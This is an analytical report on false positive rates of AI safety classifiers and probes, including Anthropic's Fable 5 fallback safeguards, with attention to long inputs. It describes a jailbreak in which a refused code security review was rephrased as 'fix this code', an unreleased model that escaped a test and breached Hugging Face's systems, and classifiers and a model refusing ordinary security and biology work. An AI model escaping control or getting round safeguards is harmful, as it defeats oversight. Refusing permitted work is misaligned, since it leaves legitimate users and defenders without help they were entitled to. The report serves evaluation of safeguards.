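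### Averages and maximums at 900,000 tokens

How a system combines scores matters even more on extremely long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that use the internal activity of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They padded harmless coding requests with ordinary code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the probes in the table had been trained only on shorter inputs, and their thresholds had also been set using short prompts.

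| How the probe combines scores | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest point of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest single tokens (20 parallel scores) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

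On long prompts, averaging the probe's scores over all tokens nearly eliminated false positives, but only because the probe then missed almost every attack. Using the highest individual token scores caught more attacks but produced more false positives. Both methods had false positive rates of about 1% on short prompts, so a deployer who tested only those would have seen little difference between them.

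The probe in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, avoided both problems. Its long-prompt FPR represents about ten flags on 812 prompts, so the apparent rise from 0.7% could be chance. The probe's errors are clearly far from independent. Even if the short prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens, independent errors would have produced false positives on about 47% of prompts 90 times as long. The probe apparently almost never gives ordinary code a high score, regardless of length.

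This is encouraging for long documents, but a real interview differs from padding. Kramár and colleagues also tested harmless multi-turn conversations about security, designed to resemble attacks that turn malicious only after several turns. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of these and 6.7% of short harmless security questions. The percentages imply only 61 conversations, so this difference may be chance too. The probe that uses a running average flagged 75% of the conversations and 17% of the short questions, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. A tutoring log from a security course could easily be wrongly flagged in the same way.

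Training on long prompts also worked. A probe trained this way, which used a weighted average over the whole prompt, flagged 1.17% of the harmless long prompts and missed 1.34% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

### Examples of the right length

A classifier can also learn to treat length as a sign of attack. In Kale and Vishwanath's study, seven numbers describing position and length did almost as well as a probe, but the four position numbers alone reached an AUROC of only 0.80 to 0.86. When the harmless inputs contained added text of similar length, all seven together reached only 0.59 to 0.65. A detector that learns this shortcut would be more likely to flag a long FAQ because of its length.

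Detectors that compare a text with stored examples have a related problem. One, kNNGuard, stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples for each task. It finds the 13 examples that produce the most similar internal activity in a language model to the new text, then takes a vote of their labels, giving closer examples more weight. It does the same with embeddings and combines the two scores.

Ronchetti (2026) found in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* that the first branch works poorly when the stored examples are short and the new text is long. On a content-safety benchmark, its AUROC averaged 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens but 0.554 for those over 1,000, little better than guessing. The internal activity changes with length, so a long text doesn't closely resemble any of the short examples, harmful or harmless.

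Ronchetti then added a second set of examples, all longer than 512 tokens, and used it for every text over 256 tokens. This raised the AUROC on the longest texts to 0.722, recovering nearly 90% of the loss. Combining short and long examples in a single set gave only 0.672 and slightly reduced accuracy on short texts.

Scoring the text at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the AUROC further, to 0.828. Using only the highest score gave 0.815. The difference is small, but it suggests that averaging can make a system less sensitive to one odd window without losing accuracy. The audit reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show how many harmless long texts kNNGuard would block at a usable threshold.

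The software company ServiceNow trained its classifier AprielGuard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, including more than 100,000 harmless conversations of various lengths. AprielGuard processes a long text whole and classifies it separately for harmful content and for attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) tested it on 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including conversations, incident summaries and operational reports.

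| Verdict | FPR, public benchmarks | FPR, long inputs | Caught, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 11% | 1% | 96% |
| Attack | 11% | 11% | 98% |

The FPR was no higher on the long inputs than on the public benchmarks, which again suggests that length alone doesn't raise it. Still, an 11% FPR for attacks would block about one in nine legitimate long documents. If 1% of inputs contained attacks, only about 8% of the flagged inputs would contain one.

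The gap between the two verdicts could mean that the form of these documents triggers the attack verdict. But some of the attack-free texts may contain harmful content, and a flag on one of those would count as a false positive for attacks even though the text wasn't harmless. The test set is also small. If about half the inputs were free of attacks, 11% is only about 15 texts, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were conversations.

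In the same paper, Kasundra and colleagues split long inputs into overlapping windows, scored each with the attack detector Prompt Guard 2, and used the highest score. The false positive rate for attacks was 17% on the public benchmarks and 71% on records of agents at work, which were up to 32,000 tokens long. The same detector had flagged almost nothing in Liu's test on much shorter tool outputs.

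Accumulated errors across windows probably explain part of this increase. They can't be the only cause of false positives on these records, because Granite Guardian 3.2-5B flagged 90% of the attack-free ones, and the paper doesn't mention splitting inputs for that classifier. The records contain system messages, reasoning steps and tool calls, any of which might look like an attack. AprielGuard flagged only 1% of the attack-free records, but its developers also built the benchmark and trained the classifier on similar records.

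## Anthropic's misuse classifiers in production

Anthropic's misuse classifiers flag text mainly for its subject, such as weapons or cyberattacks, rather than its form. They are included here for comparison because Anthropic has published figures from real traffic, which no maker of a format-based filter seems to have done. A 2025 prototype refused 44% of traffic, and a 2026 successor refused 0.05% of queries. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, intervened in just under 5% of sessions. All three figures include correct flags as well as false positives, and their units differ.

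### From 44% of traffic to 0.05% of queries

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds of content, which are used to train two classifiers. One screens the user's prompt, and the other scores the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

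The second classifier has an advantage with long documents because it never processes them. If the support manager pastes in her 60-item FAQ, it checks only the summary. It can still stop a many-shot jailbreak, because that attack succeeds only if the model writes something harmful. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues report that none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking.

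The prompt classifier is more sensitive to a prompt's form. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise disguise the answer, so a set of cipher exercises might trigger it.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, because Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first. They then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. With the improved method, classifiers covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

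A version of the classifiers limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would be refused more often than the average suggests.

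*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which screens text in two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange using the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation. If the score is high enough, a second classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means that the classifiers score real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Roughly 109 in every 110 exchanges the probe flagged would therefore have been allowed after some extra computation.

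Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the year before. Their own measurements of four systems suggest a much smaller improvement:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.89 |
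| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.51 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two before it, 12 to 14 more per 100,000, but uses about an eighth of the compute of the more efficient one, which seems worthwhile. The last column is less certain, since the final system's figure is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

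The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, far below most measured rates for injection detectors. The precision is unknown. If, for example, one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, one refusal in five would be correct.

The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over everything people ask Claude, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They don't report refusals by length. The probe smooths its scores with a running average so that one odd word can't trigger it. In Google's tests on Gemini, a probe that used a running average flagged a much larger share of very long harmless prompts than of short ones. Anthropic trains its probe differently, and its second stage should catch many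 such errors, but the 0.05% rate may not hold for a 20,000-token transcript.

### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When one of them flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and will "sometimes catch harmless requests". The announcement doesn't include how many of the flagged sessions were harmless.

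Many of the flagged requests were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. The company calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. A teacher who pasted in a biology exam in June would probably have got her answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, regardless of the exam's layout.

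*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the best clue to the share of false positives. It reports that an update two months later, on 7 August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. If the classifier missed little of that research, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

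The cybersecurity classifier first became stricter. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it because researchers at Amazon had got around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July. Willison (2026), relaying security specialist Katie Moussouris's account, says the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues and, when it refused, asked it to "fix this code" instead.

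Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. These false positives are hard to avoid when the attack is a request for a bug fix, because the attacker's wording differs little from an ordinary programmer's.

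Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says its cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because an intervention can be correct. Axios also gives an 85% figure for biology, presumably referring to the August improvement, since the system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

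Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers refusals, but the company doesn't appear to have published a false positive rate for that model.

### Anthropic's definition of a false positive

The 60% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't meant to block. This definition excludes some legitimate work that the classifier is meant to block.

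In a separate explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but blocks a large fraction of them. The last category, benign use, includes debugging, incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it.

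If the classifier blocks a penetration tester who has a signed contract, a user would call that a false positive because the work is harmless. Anthropic would call the block correct because the classifier has no access to the contract. Blocking someone who is investigating a break-in is an error under either definition. Anthropic could therefore report a large fall in false positives even if penetration testers were blocked as often as before.

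### What a false positive costs the user

The 2025 classifiers refused flagged prompts, so a user whose prompt was wrongly flagged got no answer. Fable 5's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which Anthropic calls a far better experience than a refusal. The difference between the two models would hardly matter for shortening an FAQ, but it matters more on long jobs, since Anthropic says Fable 5's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task.

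The fallback also makes it easier for a provider to accept more false positives, since each one does less damage. Anthropic said openly that it had accepted broad classifiers in order to release the model sooner, and it might not have dared to refuse nearly all biology questions outright. (Azure's annotate-only mode goes further, as a flag there costs the user nothing but also stops nothing.)

Security professionals reported that the classifiers blocked ordinary work. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who said Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. It also reports that, according to security veteran Matt Suiche, the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. These are individual reports from the days after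 the launch and can't establish a false positive rate, but they describe whole kinds of ordinary work rather than a few unusual prompts.

Independent testers ran into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's fallback rate varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Anyone whose work resembled that benchmark was in effect using Opus 4.8, and could not have predicted this from the average fallback rate of under 5% of sessions.

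A third option is to apply for an exemption. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program loosen safeguards for approved people and organisations. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found an oversight that could be fixed by changing one line, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He objected that applying would mean waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He used an open model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and fix the problem instead.

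Applying for an exemption is a nuisance, but it has a lasting benefit for a laboratory that does the same research every week. It takes far more effort than it is worth for an engineer with a one-line fix, and it comes too late for someone responding to a break-in in progress. Users also need to know what set off the filter. This is fairly obvious when the subject is malware, but a manager whose FAQ looks like a many-shot attack would not know what to ask for.

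False positives also hurt the provider. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### Whether blocking defenders helps attackers

Anthropic justifies its wide safety margin by arguing that a needless fallback annoys someone, whereas help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and that the early steps of vaccine and weapons research can look identical. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic adds that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers, which would have denied the model to everyone, including biologists.

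The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor in this way.

In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that this calculation omits the harm refusals do to defenders. After each refusal, a defender has to work by hand, and the time lost during a live attack helps the attacker. Attackers don't face this delay, because they can use open models that rarely refuse, or can remove the safety training from one.

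Bianco's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to an open model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused or say how long the delay was, so the incident isn't evidence about Anthropic's classifiers in particular. It does show that the problem he describes occurs in practice, even at a company better equipped than most to work around it.

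The disagreement mostly depends on whether attackers can get the blocked capability elsewhere. In the Amazon case they could, since Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Blocking that work on Fable 5 therefore gave very little protection. It should also have hindered defenders very little, since the fallback model could do the same work, though the engineer complained that the older model tried to stop him too.

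Bianco's argument has little force for biology if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities found nowhere else, because an attacker couldn't simply switch to another model. The argument is strongest for debugging, log analysis and incident response, which Anthropic itself doesn't want to block. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready, which seems sensible whether or not the broader argument is right.

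### Rates per session, per request and per document

It is tempting to conclude that Fable 5's classifiers, at just under 5%, flag a hundred times as much as the system that refused 0.05%. But the first figure counts sessions with at least one flag, and the second counts single queries. If every session had 100 requests and each had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the share of sessions with a flag would be

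$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{100} \approx 4.9\%$$

The two systems could then be equally strict. But real flags cluster within sessions, because a virologist's questions are nearly all about virology. If the classifiers flagged every request in 5% of sessions and none in the rest, the rate per request would also be 5%. For sessions of this length, a 5% session rate is compatible with any request rate from 0.05% to 5%, and Anthropic's announcement gives no session lengths to narrow this range. Blocked-task rates for agents likewise exceed the rates per tool output, because one task can include many tool outputs.

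Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, so their 0.38% from 2025 is in a different unit from the other figures. A conversation with ten prompts has ten chances of a refusal, which may explain part of the gap between 0.38% and the 0.073% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation. The two systems also differed in subject matter and thresholds.

The Axios report uses "interventions per session", which is a count. If someone's sessions each used to contain ten interventions and now contain four, the count has fallen by 60%, but every session still contains at least one. A 60% drop in the count therefore doesn't show that the share of sessions with an intervention fell from the original 5% to 2%.

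None of these rates measures how likely a particular document is to be flagged. Suppose the support manager pastes in her FAQ and asks ten questions about it. A classifier that reads each answer together with the whole conversation will read the FAQ ten times, so if something in it triggers a flag, one document could produce ten flagged requests and one flagged session. If a researcher instead pastes 50 interviews into one prompt, a single bad passage produces one flagged request for all 50, although the other 49 were fine.

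To measure a per-document flag rate, a deployer has to submit each document in a new session with the same short request and count how many are flagged. With Fable 5, the deployer has to count fallback notices, because a test that looked only for refusals would record an answer from Opus 4.8 as a success.
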